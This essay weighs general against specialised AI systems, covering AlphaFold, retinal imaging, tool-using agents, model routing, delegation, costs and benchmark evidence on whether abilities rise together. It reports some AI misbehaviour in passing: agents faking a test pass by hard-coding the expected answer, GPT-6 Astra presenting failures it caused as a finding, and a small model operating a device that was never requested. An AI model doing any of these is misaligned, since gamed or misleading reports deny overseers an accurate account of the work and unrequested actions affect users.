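Narrowly trained systems still need good data. Rasp and colleagues found strong biases in places with few weather stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial station readings per hour, taken from estimates of the atmosphere at random locations.

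A developer could train a general model on weather grids too, but it is less clear that language would help. Rezaee's review described some forecasting systems that were no less accurate after the language model was removed. However, Xu et al. cite a larger study that found a benefit and attributed the earlier result to too few tests. Language is more likely to help when the forecast depends on written information, such as a forecast of whether officials will order an evacuation.

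### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. Measuring it in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's first AlphaFold won the 2018 contest for predicting protein structures by a small margin, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). AlphaFold 2, which won the 2020 contest by a large one, works like this:

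1. The input is the protein's sequence, a string of letters that each stand for one of 20 amino acids.
2. Software searches databases for similar sequences, mostly from other species, and lines them up. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often comes with a matching change in the other. For example, one species might have a positive charge at position 10 and a negative one at position 80, while another species has the reverse.
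3. AlphaFold builds one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. A protein with 300 amino acids has 90,000 entries in the second table.
4. A neural network repeatedly uses each table to update the other. It also compares pairs in groups of three, because distances have to be consistent. If A is 6 units from B, and B is 5 units from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 units apart.
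5. A second network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece, and works out where it goes and which way it faces.
6. The predicted structure goes back into the system, which refines it over several passes.
7. AlphaFold gives each part of the structure a confidence score, so biologists know which parts to trust.

Several of these steps depend on knowledge of proteins. The aligned sequences provide evidence from evolution, the groups of three build in geometry, and the rigid pieces reflect the chemistry of the chain. AlphaFold 2 also learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about 50 years, and a general method could not have replaced those measurements.

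Other parts of AlphaFold 2 came from general AI research. It uses attention, the mechanism transformers use to weigh how relevant the parts of an input are to each other. Its training included filling in hidden letters in the aligned sequences, much as language models are trained to fill in missing words. DeepMind then trained it further on its own most confident predictions, another technique that works in many fields.

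AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, relies more on general methods than AlphaFold 2 did. It handles DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins, and does less processing of the aligned sequences. It starts with atoms in random positions and gradually removes the noise, as many image generators do, whereas AlphaFold 2 moved rigid pieces. It also predicts proteins better. This partly supports Sutton's bitter lesson, since DeepMind could drop some expert knowledge and still improve the results. But AlphaFold 3 keeps the table of pairs and the groups of three, and it trains only on biological molecules.

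AlphaFold 3's closest competitors are also specialists. *Benchmarking open-source tools* finds it better at predicting structures than Boltz-2, a 2025 system that can also estimate how strongly a drug binds to a protein. These comparisons don't include general models, so they can't be used to measure any gap between specialised and general systems. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did poorly on the biology benchmark described earlier, but its tasks were about the properties of sequences, so the results don't show how well a general model would predict a structure.

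### Medical images

A specialised system has fewer of these advantages when it reads medical images. There is no exact simulator of disease, and experts often disagree about the right label. Photographs of the eye also share edges, colours and textures with everyday photographs, so a network can learn useful skills from pictures of dogs and cars.

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) tested this on four tasks involving the retina in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* They compared RETFound, a model with 303 million parameters and special training on retinal images, with models about a tenth of its size trained on everyday photographs. They fine-tuned every model on each task.

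The small models came first on three of the four tasks. The best one sorted scans into eight categories with 97.96% accuracy, compared with 97.29% for RETFound. The scores for grading swelling caused by diabetes were 99.24% and 99.06%. A small model also ranked first at detecting glaucoma. RETFound came first only at grading diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels, with 71.15% accuracy. This was the hardest task, with five grades of severity and very uneven numbers of examples.

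Some of these leads are too small to mean much. The spacing of the scores for diabetic swelling suggests that the test had about 530 images, in which case the winner got one more right than RETFound. The researchers also reported each model's best score during training, which makes small differences even less reliable. So special training on retinal images seems to have made little difference to the easier tasks.

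Broad training made a large difference. Isztl and colleagues also trained some of the small networks from scratch, using only the images for the task. These purely narrow systems scored on average 5 to 18 percentage points below the models with earlier training, depending on the task. One network graded diabetic swelling with 78.99% accuracy when trained from scratch and 99.24% when first trained on everyday photographs.

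However, the winning fine-tuned models could only classify retinal images, so the study shows the value of broad training rather than of a general-purpose finished system. It didn't test large general models such as Gemini. Specialised training still seems to help with medical images more widely, since MedGemma beat much larger general models.

### Whose ability a combined system shows

A general system doesn't have to match Stockfish or AlphaFold if it can use them. *Zephyrus* (2025), for example, describes a language model of the same name that writes Python code to look up past weather, find places on a map and run forecasting models. If someone asks whether Friday will be wetter in Oslo or Zurich, Zephyrus can choose the tools and compare the results, but the accuracy of the rain forecast still depends on the forecasting model.

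To divide the credit, someone would have to test the parts separately. Suppose a general model alone solves 20 of 100 problems, a specialised tool run by a simple script solves 60, and the two together solve 90. Adding the general model to the tool gains 30 problems, but adding the tool to the general model gains 70. A common solution, the Shapley value, averages what each part contributes when it comes first and when it comes second:

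general model: (20 + 30) / 2 = 25

specialised tool: (60 + 70) / 2 = 65

In the robot test described earlier, adding a general coordinator and other parts to a collection of specialised policies raised the success rate by less than five percentage points, so most of the system's success came from the policies.

Bhaskar and colleagues provide a more detailed case, although they built the specialist into the system instead of letting a language model call it. Their system, Queen, joins a small general language model to the Leela network, so that the language model can read the network's internal activity. They trained the connection with questions about chess positions, such as which pieces could give check. Queen then learned to explain its moves from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. At this stage, the team measured what happened without the Leela network or without the training questions:

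| Version | Rating | Good first moves in tactical puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,782 | 73.9% |
| No Leela network | 514 | 9.7% |
| No training questions | 514 | 1.3% |

The 514 is the rating for losing all 32 games. The language model was hopeless at chess without the Leela network, but the network did not help a language model that hadn't learned to read it. Novaknown compares the 514 with Queen's final rating of 2,697. This exaggerates the network's contribution, because Queen gained the last 915 points in seven further rounds of training.

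Specialised systems helped in those rounds too. Queen explained positions by examining what might happen after its three most promising moves, and Stockfish's evaluations determined which explanations it would learn from. The first version also played better when it learned from simple examples based on Stockfish's older hand-written rules than from examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. Its rating was 2,115 with the Stockfish examples and 1,782 with GPT-5.6 Sol's.

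Queen is still 290 points weaker than the Leela network alone, so the language model added explanations rather than playing strength. Queen's explanations were also weaker than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading general model. Queen scored 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.61, although GPT-5.6 Sol was also the judge. The engine is the better choice for winning, but someone who wants to learn may prefer Queen because it plays far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and can give reasons for its moves.

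Anyone who makes the tool argument therefore concedes that specialists do some tasks better, and assumes that somebody has already built them. But a general system that writes software might build its own. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays chess much better than Magnus Carlsen. If a general agent wrote one, it would deserve credit for the result, just as Drexler's development service would, even though the engine was narrow. For chess, the agent would need little more than the rules. For proteins, it would need the measured structures, which are public, and enough computing power to learn from them.

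## What one general system costs against many specialised ones

A developer who trains a separate specialist for every task pays the full cost of training each time, while one who trains a general model pays a large cost once and then a small cost to adapt it to each task. Which approach is cheaper to build depends largely on the number of tasks, but running the systems and connecting them to each other also costs money.

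### Building the systems

Suppose a general model costs F to train and f to adapt to each task, while a specialist trained from scratch costs s. For n tasks, the general approach costs F + nf and the specialists cost ns. The general approach is cheaper when

n > F / (s − f)

Developers often measure training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. If F is 10²⁵ operations, s is 10²² and f is 10¹⁹, the general model takes fewer total operations to train than the specialised ones once there are about 1,001 tasks. If training a separate system for each task takes 10²⁵ operations, the general model takes fewer once there are two tasks.

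Matthew Barnett's criticism of Drexler's report rests on this arithmetic. He argues that training a separate system for each task might have made sense in 2018, when budgets were tiny, but not once adequate performance took 10²⁵ operations. In his hypothetical example, developers can automate each task from scratch for $1 trillion, or build a general system for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for $1 billion. The first task costs the same either way, but 100 tasks would cost $100 trillion with separate systems and about $1.1 trillion with the general one.

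The formula assumes that both approaches work equally well, which isn't yet true of chess or weather forecasting. Many tasks also need far less than 10²⁵ operations. DeepMind's chess transformer is far smaller than a foundation model, so a company that wanted only a chess program would waste a lot of money by training a foundation model first.

Most companies never pay directly to train a general model. A company that downloads a free model pays none of the training cost and only has to compare the cost of adapting the model with the cost of building a specialised system, which makes adaptation look even better. A company that rents a model pays a share of the training cost through the price. Barnett expected that only a few firms could afford to train the leading models, so even an economy full of specialised AI products would depend on those firms.

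### Running them

A language model does roughly two operations per connection for each token it processes. A general model with 100 billion connections needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and a specialist with 10 billion needs 2 × 10¹⁰. If training the specialist from scratch took 10²² operations, it would have to process about 56 billion tokens to save that many. If a developer could make it by fine-tuning an existing small model with 10¹⁹ operations, it would have to process only about 56 million. Small specialists are therefore most attractive for repetitive work in large volumes, and fine-tuning is usually the way to make one with the least computation.

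In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA argue that small models can do most of the language work inside agents. They count a model as small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 mostly meant fewer than 10 billion connections. An agent may call a language model dozens of times to choose a tool, fill in a form or summarise a page. These calls use only a few of a large model's abilities, and the answers have to be in an exact format because other software reads them. The researchers say a model with 7 billion connections is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They would keep large models for open-ended conversation and general reasoning. According to *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running language models, the NVIDIA researchers estimated that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the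 large-model calls in three open agent systems.

The NVIDIA researchers also discuss several objections, including that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. They reply that small models can be fine-tuned for the task, that developers can afford to let them reason for longer, and that agents break problems into pieces too simple to need deep understanding. The last reply works only if the agent breaks up the problem well, which may itself take a large model.

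Another objection is that large providers can keep their chips busy, which lowers their cost per token. Suppose that on chips that are always busy, a small model costs $0.20 per million tokens and a large model costs $2. If the small model does a rare task that keeps its chips busy only 5% of the time, its cost rises to $4. A large model that serves thousands of customers and keeps its chips busy 80% of the time costs $2.50. The researchers accept that this objection is valid and that which model costs less varies from case to case, though they expect better scheduling software to help small models. They also concede that the industry has a head start with large models, after investing an estimated $57 billion in the infrastructure to run them.

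### Tests of small models in agents

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, tested the NVIDIA argument on a home-automation system already in use. The system calls a language model for five tasks: working out what the user wants, classifying the action, choosing which devices to operate, planning longer automations and writing code for them. On the first four, the team found no statistically significant difference between the best small model and Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger model rented from Anthropic. On writing code, the small model succeeded in 40 of 50 cases and Claude in all 50.

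Choosing devices accounted for 81% of the cost of using Claude for everything, because each of those calls included a list of every device in the building. A model with 12 billion connections got 95.7% of these calls right. The most expensive calls were therefore not the ones that most needed a large model. The team then tried three arrangements in a real home, with a person judging the results:

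| Arrangement | Requests handled correctly | Cost of rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for everything | 40 of 46 | $2.47 |
| Large model for planning and code only | 39 of 46 | $0.70 |
| Small models for everything | 36 of 46 | $0 |

The costs don't include the computer that ran the small models. Some small models were also unsafe in ways that weren't visible in an average score. When a user asked for a device that the building didn't have, one small model operated some device anyway 87.2% of the time.

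The small models in this test were general models that nobody had trained for home automation. Their size, rather than any specialisation, made them cheap. Arguments about cost often link small size with specialisation, but a small model can still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a poem.

Replacing a large model with a small one often works badly if nothing else changes. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes an agent that was 97.3% accurate with a leading model at $0.22 per query. Small models often did poorly in software designed for large ones, but after changes to that software, a small model performed about as well as the leading one for 8% of the cost. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, reports a similar saving on a banking test after adapting the instructions to each model. That figure leaves out developers' time. If the changes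 cost $20,000 in developers' time and saved $0.20 per query, it would take 100,000 queries to recover the cost.

Mistakes can also cancel out the savings. Suppose a small model costs 2 cents per request and gets 10% wrong, while a large one costs 22 cents and gets 3% wrong. If each mistake costs L dollars to put right, the average costs are

small model: 0.02 + 0.10L

large model: 0.22 + 0.03L

The small model is cheaper only if a mistake costs less than about $2.86. A mistake might cost less than that when sorting photographs, but probably not when processing insurance claims.

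### Distillation

Distillation means training a small model to imitate a large one. The NVIDIA researchers suggest recording an agent's calls to a large model, removing private data and grouping the calls by type of task. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough to fine-tune a small model. The large model's answers can serve as training data, so ordinary use of the agent gradually produces what is needed to train a cheaper replacement for the large model. NVIDIA's programming team used a similar method when it fine-tuned Nano for the olympiad on another model's solutions.

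*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) reports that training a small model on a procedure can make it much cheaper to automate. A large model normally has to process the whole procedure, such as the steps for handling a refund, every time it replies. A model with 8 billion parameters that had been trained on the procedure reached 87% to 98% of a leading model's quality, and each conversation cost 128 to 462 times less. The savings were greater for more complex procedures. But when the refund policy changes, someone has to retrain the small model, whereas a general model only needs new instructions.

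Distilled specialists are cheap partly because somebody has already paid for the general model they imitate. They make general ability cheaper to use, but they aren't evidence that an industry could have saved F by not building general models.

### Choosing a model for each request

A company that uses both cheap and expensive models needs a way to choose between them, and programs called routers do this automatically. Some routers try a cheap model first and move to a better one if the answer looks poor, while others predict which model will be best before any model answers.

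*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers with always using the best single model, which in its main cost test was GPT-5. The best router matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several others, including a commercial router from OpenRouter, couldn't match it at any price, though OpenRouter's chose from a different set of models. In a separate test with 20 small models, routers often failed to pick the few that answered correctly. On questions that at most three of the models got right, two of the leading routers chose a correct model less than a quarter of the time.

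One reason is that the difficulty of a task isn't always clear from the request. The founder of Martian, which makes routers, says it is difficult to predict the best model from a user's first message alone, according to 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese news report on the router business. "Fix this bug" could mean correcting a typo or redesigning a database.

Routers also cost money to build, because developers usually have to run many models on sample requests to learn what each does well. Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, calculate when a router has earned this back:

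requests needed = set-up cost / saving per request

Testing each of 10 models on 10,000 requests would cost $1,000 at 1 cent per request. If the router then saved 0.2 cents per request, it would break even after 500,000 requests. Lai and colleagues' router uses 33% to 41% of the usual test results, and breaks even 1.9 to 9.5 times sooner than the conventional router that does so soonest. The home-automation system avoids most of this expense because its software already specifies the kind of each call, so engineers can assign a model to each kind in advance.

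### Errors at the joins

Suppose a job passes through ten narrow systems, and each does its step correctly 98% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and nothing corrects them, the chance that the whole job is right is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a task passes through 50 specialised systems, each right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 36%. To be right 98% of the time over ten steps, each system would have to be about 99.8% reliable.

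A single general system that made mistakes at the same rate would do better than a collection of specialists only if passing work between the specialists caused further errors. If each of the nine handovers also garbled the work 1% of the time, the specialists' chance of success would fall from 82% to about 75%.

Handovers cause errors in practice. Mane (2026), a software engineer who divides his own work between large and small models, gives the example of an instruction to "update the config to match" in his article *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*. This seemingly mechanical task may require deciding which of two conflicting settings is the intended one. A cheap model picks one confidently, and every later step relies on that choice. In the home-automation test, some correctly written programs failed because a function in the surrounding software always gave them an empty list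 of readings, so their readings stayed at zero. Testing each call separately had not revealed the fault.

If checks between steps caught and corrected 80% of the mistakes in the ten-step job, the chance of success would rise from 82% to 96%. But small models can be poor at checking their own work. Mane gave agents a task that should have ended in a failed test, and in 10 of 13 configurations the agent faked a pass by writing in the expected answer. He therefore has a large model review the work. This saves money only if the reviewer can read a short summary of the changes. If it has to read everything the small model read, the company pays the large model's higher price for that reading.

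Connecting specialised steps can also reduce the number of tokens a job uses when engineers know the steps in advance. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) compared a specialised system for building agents with two general coding agents. The specialised system used about 55,000 tokens per agent, while the general ones used more than a million each, partly because they had to work out a procedure. The specialised system's agents also made fewer errors when calling tools. But they followed the required process only 54.68% of the time, compared with 51.57% for the better of the two general systems, so none of the three was reliable.

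### One model in many roles

Handovers are easier when every part of a team is a copy of the same general model. One copy can explain a problem to another in ordinary language, and a developer can create a new role by writing a paragraph of instructions. Copies might take specialised roles, such as planning a program, searching the existing code or running tests, but each could do any of the others' jobs.

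In *Delegent*, Gu and Lin (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on a set of long programming tasks. On 98% of the tasks, the model leading the work started helpers that were copies of itself, and these helpers accounted for 53% of the cost. Gu and Lin then replaced the helpers with small models and told the leading model to delegate the searching and testing but do the main programming itself.

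| Helpers | Delegation instructions | Tasks solved (of 50) | Cost of GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion connections | Yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5, 2 billion connections | Yes | 30 | 34% |
| MiniCPM5, 2 billion connections | No | 22 | 51% |

Better instructions cut the cost by 40% without changing the model. Replacing the copies with small models saved about another quarter of the original cost. Paying a provider to run Qwen3.8 would raise the total from 33% to 38% of the original cost, though the typical task took 38 minutes instead of 25. With 50 tasks, a difference of a few tasks solved could be chance.

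The small models could not have done this work alone. On 30 of the same tasks, Qwen3.8 solved five by itself and MiniCPM5 solved none. They were useful because a stronger general model decided what to give them and read their reports before acting on them. This looks much like the arrangement that both Hassabis and Drexler, in his later work, expect, except that the helpers here are also general models.

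Delegation saved the most on long tasks. On tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have made more than 200 calls, delegating cut the cost to about a quarter. On tasks of fewer than 25 calls, it cut the cost only to about 60%, and 11% of those tasks cost more with delegation than without it.

### What companies buy

Businesses mostly pay for leading general models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a market report from a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, puts business spending on generative AI at $177 billion by September 2026. The companies that develop the leading models received 69% of it, up from 50% a year earlier. Open-source models accounted for 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. If the two figures cover the same usage, companies paid less than a fifth as much per unit for open-source models as for the rest. The figures don't include purpose-built systems such as weather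 models, and most popular open-source language models are general too, so they don't measure how much companies use narrow AI.

Many companies buy from more than one developer. *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, found that 78% of the technology chiefs who responded used OpenAI's models in their products or operations and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. More than a third preferred models that only their developers control. The Decoder reports that they cited faster improvement, data security and a shortage of in-house AI specialists. A company without such specialists may find it cheaper to rent a large general model than to employ people to adapt and maintain several small ones.

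Rising bills are making companies more selective. In June 2026, analysts at the bank UBS reported that about 60% of the firms they had surveyed were limiting their AI spending, mainly by adding controls on token use. Firms were also sending simple tasks to cheaper models. According to 赵, in *瑞银发现：60%已开始控制AI支出*, a Chinese news report on the research, Anthropic's prices at the time ranged from $5 per million output tokens for its cheapest model to $50 for its most expensive. One large international bank had started running Qwen, a free Chinese model, on its own computers for some of its work, but still paid for Claude.

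## Whether ability rises across many tasks at once

A company that builds its work around a general model gains most if each new version is better at everything the company uses it for. The owner of a narrow system can't expect this, because a better chess engine doesn't improve weather forecasts. If progress on a few underlying abilities improves performance on many tasks at once, generality is worth more than a comparison of today's systems would suggest. But a general model is more like a bundle of specialists if developers have to improve its performance on each task separately.

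### A few abilities behind many tasks

Ngo objected to Drexler's account of AI services partly because people use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. A stronger version of this idea is that people can learn so many tasks so quickly because of only a few factors, such as the ability to absorb culture, and that almost every task requires a near-human level of these factors. On this view, an AI system below that level would do worse than people at nearly everything. Once it reached that level, it would overtake people at many tasks within a short time.

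Suppose 1,000 tasks depend on one shared ability, on which people score 100. AI overtakes people at each task when its score passes a threshold, which varies by task between 95 and 105. If AI starts at 50 and gains 5 points a year, it will beat people at none of the tasks for the first nine years, then overtake them at all 1,000 over the next two. If the thresholds were instead spread evenly from 0 to 200, AI would overtake people at 25 more tasks every year. The ability grows at the same rate in both cases, so the number of tasks at which AI beats people is a poor measure of progress until AI is close to human level.

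Chess doesn't fit this pattern, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997 with hardly any of the abilities people use for other tasks. Some exceptions are compatible with the argument, but each one weakens it.

### Thresholds and the gaps that people fill

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 dialogue about whether AI progress would be smooth. Yudkowsky said complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine smooth progress only because they don't know the details. Human history had one such threshold, involving culture or communication. Ngo thought this sharp cultural shift partly explained humanity's rapid rise, but that nothing like it would happen when developers trained AI. Yudkowsky expected AI to have its own strange thresholds.

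Ordinary improvement can produce a threshold in what a model can do. If a programming job has 20 parts and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job about 36% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 99% per part, it completes the job about 82% of the time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a similar experience with two models released in late 2025. They were only incrementally better than earlier ones, but he felt they had crossed "an invisible capability line" that opened up many harder coding problems.

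Ngo's main objection was that people will do whatever AI can't, which should make AI's effects more gradual. He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for early humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from.

Both of them could be right, at different stages. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take people the same time, and AI does any step it can do 100 times faster:

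| Steps AI can do | Speed of the project compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 100 |

While people fill the gaps, each new ability speeds up the project moderately. Closing the last gap immediately makes it about 11 times faster. Yudkowsky similarly told Ngo that he expected early AI to support industries in which people did most of the work and AI did one thing, and to have little effect on economic output until it was powerful enough to bypass the human economy entirely.

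Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about science. Ngo expected AI to become better at research than people of low ability before it became fully general. Yudkowsky thought that a language model might debate competently with an economics professor, using arguments it had read, and still have no ability to do science. AI agents have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so AI has gone well beyond repeating arguments. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky could say that these agents are much more general than the systems he was describing.

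### Whether innovation comes in large pieces

Hanson doubts that AI will advance through a few big discoveries. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, in computer science as elsewhere, although there are exceptions such as nuclear weapons. If AI is typical, no team is likely to leap far ahead of the others. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he gave the example of the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Its speed and efficiency didn't improve perfectly smoothly, but even the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total improvement.

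Yudkowsky offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one big earthquake, shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often such events happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed a test based on how often researchers cite each other's papers. Fields differ in their average number of citations, but dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year gives most fields nearly the same distribution. For example, a paper with 200 citations in a field that averages 40 and a paper with 25 in a field that averages 5 both have five times the average, and a similar share of papers reaches that level in each field. If machine learning advanced in unusually large pieces, Hanson would expect its citations to be concentrated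 in unusually few papers. He predicted that they would not be much more concentrated than in other fields.

This test is reasonable but weak. Hanson acknowledged that citations might reflect how a paper ranks in its field rather than how large an advance it makes. The ten best papers of a dull year could then attract the same share of citations as ten breakthroughs. Researchers are also more likely to cite papers that others have already cited, which could produce the same curve in every field.

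One of Hanson's readers raised a different problem, which is that small advances can lead to a sudden change in what a technology can do. Many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb. None of them alone added to the size of the explosion, but together they took it from zero to 22 kilotons.

Hanson's claim also conflicts less with the few-factors argument than it seems to, because his claim is mainly about the size of each advance, and the argument is about how many tasks an advance improves. Both could be right if progress consists of many small improvements in training, each of which makes a model slightly better at everything. He disagrees more directly when he says that intelligence consists of many tools, none fully general, because improving one such tool would help with only some tasks.

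Small advances can also add up quickly. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but progress since then has been much faster than that estimate suggests.

### One score for many benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, make it possible to measure how far abilities rise together. The difficulty is that most models have taken only a few of the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study whose team included Shah, gave each model a single ability score, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. They predict a model's result on a benchmark with the formula

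predicted result = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how steeply results on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%. The original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with D = 2 and a = 2, the formula predicts 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5.

The team had 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. Software adjusted the abilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions were as close as possible to the real results. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, because other models have results on the benchmarks of both and so link them.

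A single ability score for each model explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The score also predicted time horizons, a measure used by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest. The ability score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while a typical single benchmark explained 62%.

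Those figures fit the few-factors argument but don't establish it. Like the g factor in human tests, this score doesn't have to come from a single ability. The models span several years, and newer ones generally had more data, more computing power and better training for every task. Phone cameras and batteries have both improved for years, so a single score for phone quality would predict both fairly well, although a better lens doesn't make a battery last longer. A stricter test would compare models of the same age, or train a model on one subject and measure its progress in others.

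The score also misses some consistent differences between models. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, the software test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues cite another analysis of almost the same data, which found that two factors explain most of the variation. The first is close to their ability score. The second, which its discoverer called "Claudiness", is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

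The same data give some evidence about thresholds. The leading models gained about 0.35 units of ability a year until April 2024, and 0.69 afterwards. Ability rose faster but did not jump, so the pattern looks more like Hanson's steady stream of advances than one huge discovery. However, a score based on 38 benchmarks could hide sudden gains on particular tasks. The method for detecting accelerations is also unreliable. When the team tested it on synthetic data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

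### Jaggedness

A model can improve overall and still be jagged, meaning that it excels at some tasks and fails at others that look similar. The research group Epoch AI, where several of Ho's team work, publishes a regularly updated version of the ability score called the Epoch Capabilities Index, with separate scores for some subjects. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these:

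| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led overall, helped by a record 170 in mathematics, but Claude would have been the better choice for a company that only wanted a model for software. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar weakness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first across 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering.

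Models with about the same overall score can perform differently on real work. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own operations and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. The index evidently leaves out something that matters for this work.

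A month earlier, the previous versions of both models had each averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). If the tasks and grading stayed the same, Claude improved greatly between versions and GPT didn't improve. The earlier models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that require judgement. For example, in one experiment GPT-6 Astra gave other models so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

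Even with a score of 65%, someone still had to find and fix the mistakes in every task. But Hong and colleagues had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. At Epoch, at least, AI is taking over tasks one at a time rather than all together.

OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between August and mid-October, the company's agents succeeded without human help in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models for users.

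That gap may exist partly because the tasks differ in difficulty. Even a perfectly general system would do better at easy tasks than at hard ones, and watching for problems may be easier than writing this kind of code. To show that the agents are jagged, someone would have to compare their performance on tasks that people find equally hard.

Other figures from OpenAI point towards abilities rising together. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the agents' success rates by how long the work would take a person:

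| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose by more than 20 percentage points. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase. The tasks also all came from AI research, so the results can't show whether agents improved equally in law or architecture.

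### Reed's argument about practice

AI research matters more than other fields if better AI researchers soon produce better AI for everything else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that they won't. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when people make it their target. Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests without becoming much more useful outside it.

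He starts from the claim that AI gets good at what it practises and isn't accumulating one general ability. His main evidence is that developers now buy large numbers of artificial environments for models to practise in. One supplier describes an engineer spending a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness. He thinks developers wouldn't need to do this if training on some tasks reliably improved all the others.

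Practice requires data, which doesn't exist in a usable form for most jobs. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. For most other jobs, models can learn only from descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He also notes that Claude can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion without being very good at it.

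Reed considers several ways around the problem. Developers could find methods that learn more from each example, but this doesn't help if there are no examples. They could simulate the missing tasks, but researchers who never see the real task can't tell whether success in the simulation carries over to it. Even in software, he says, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. Some data also can't exist in advance, because nobody knows what customers will choose until they choose it. Finally, AI could learn on the job after its release, but Reed doubts that researchers could develop a very good method for this without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

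He concludes that broad ability will come from using AI throughout the economy, which takes time. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, or that the world will look normal in 50 years.

One reader replied that the ability to handle new tasks may arrive suddenly. In an effect called grokking, a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples starts to solve new ones after much more training. Nobody knows how much training would produce a similar sudden improvement across many fields. The reader also suggested that developers could start with industries where AI is easy to introduce, perhaps including online software, and that this might supply enough varied data for models to generalise better.

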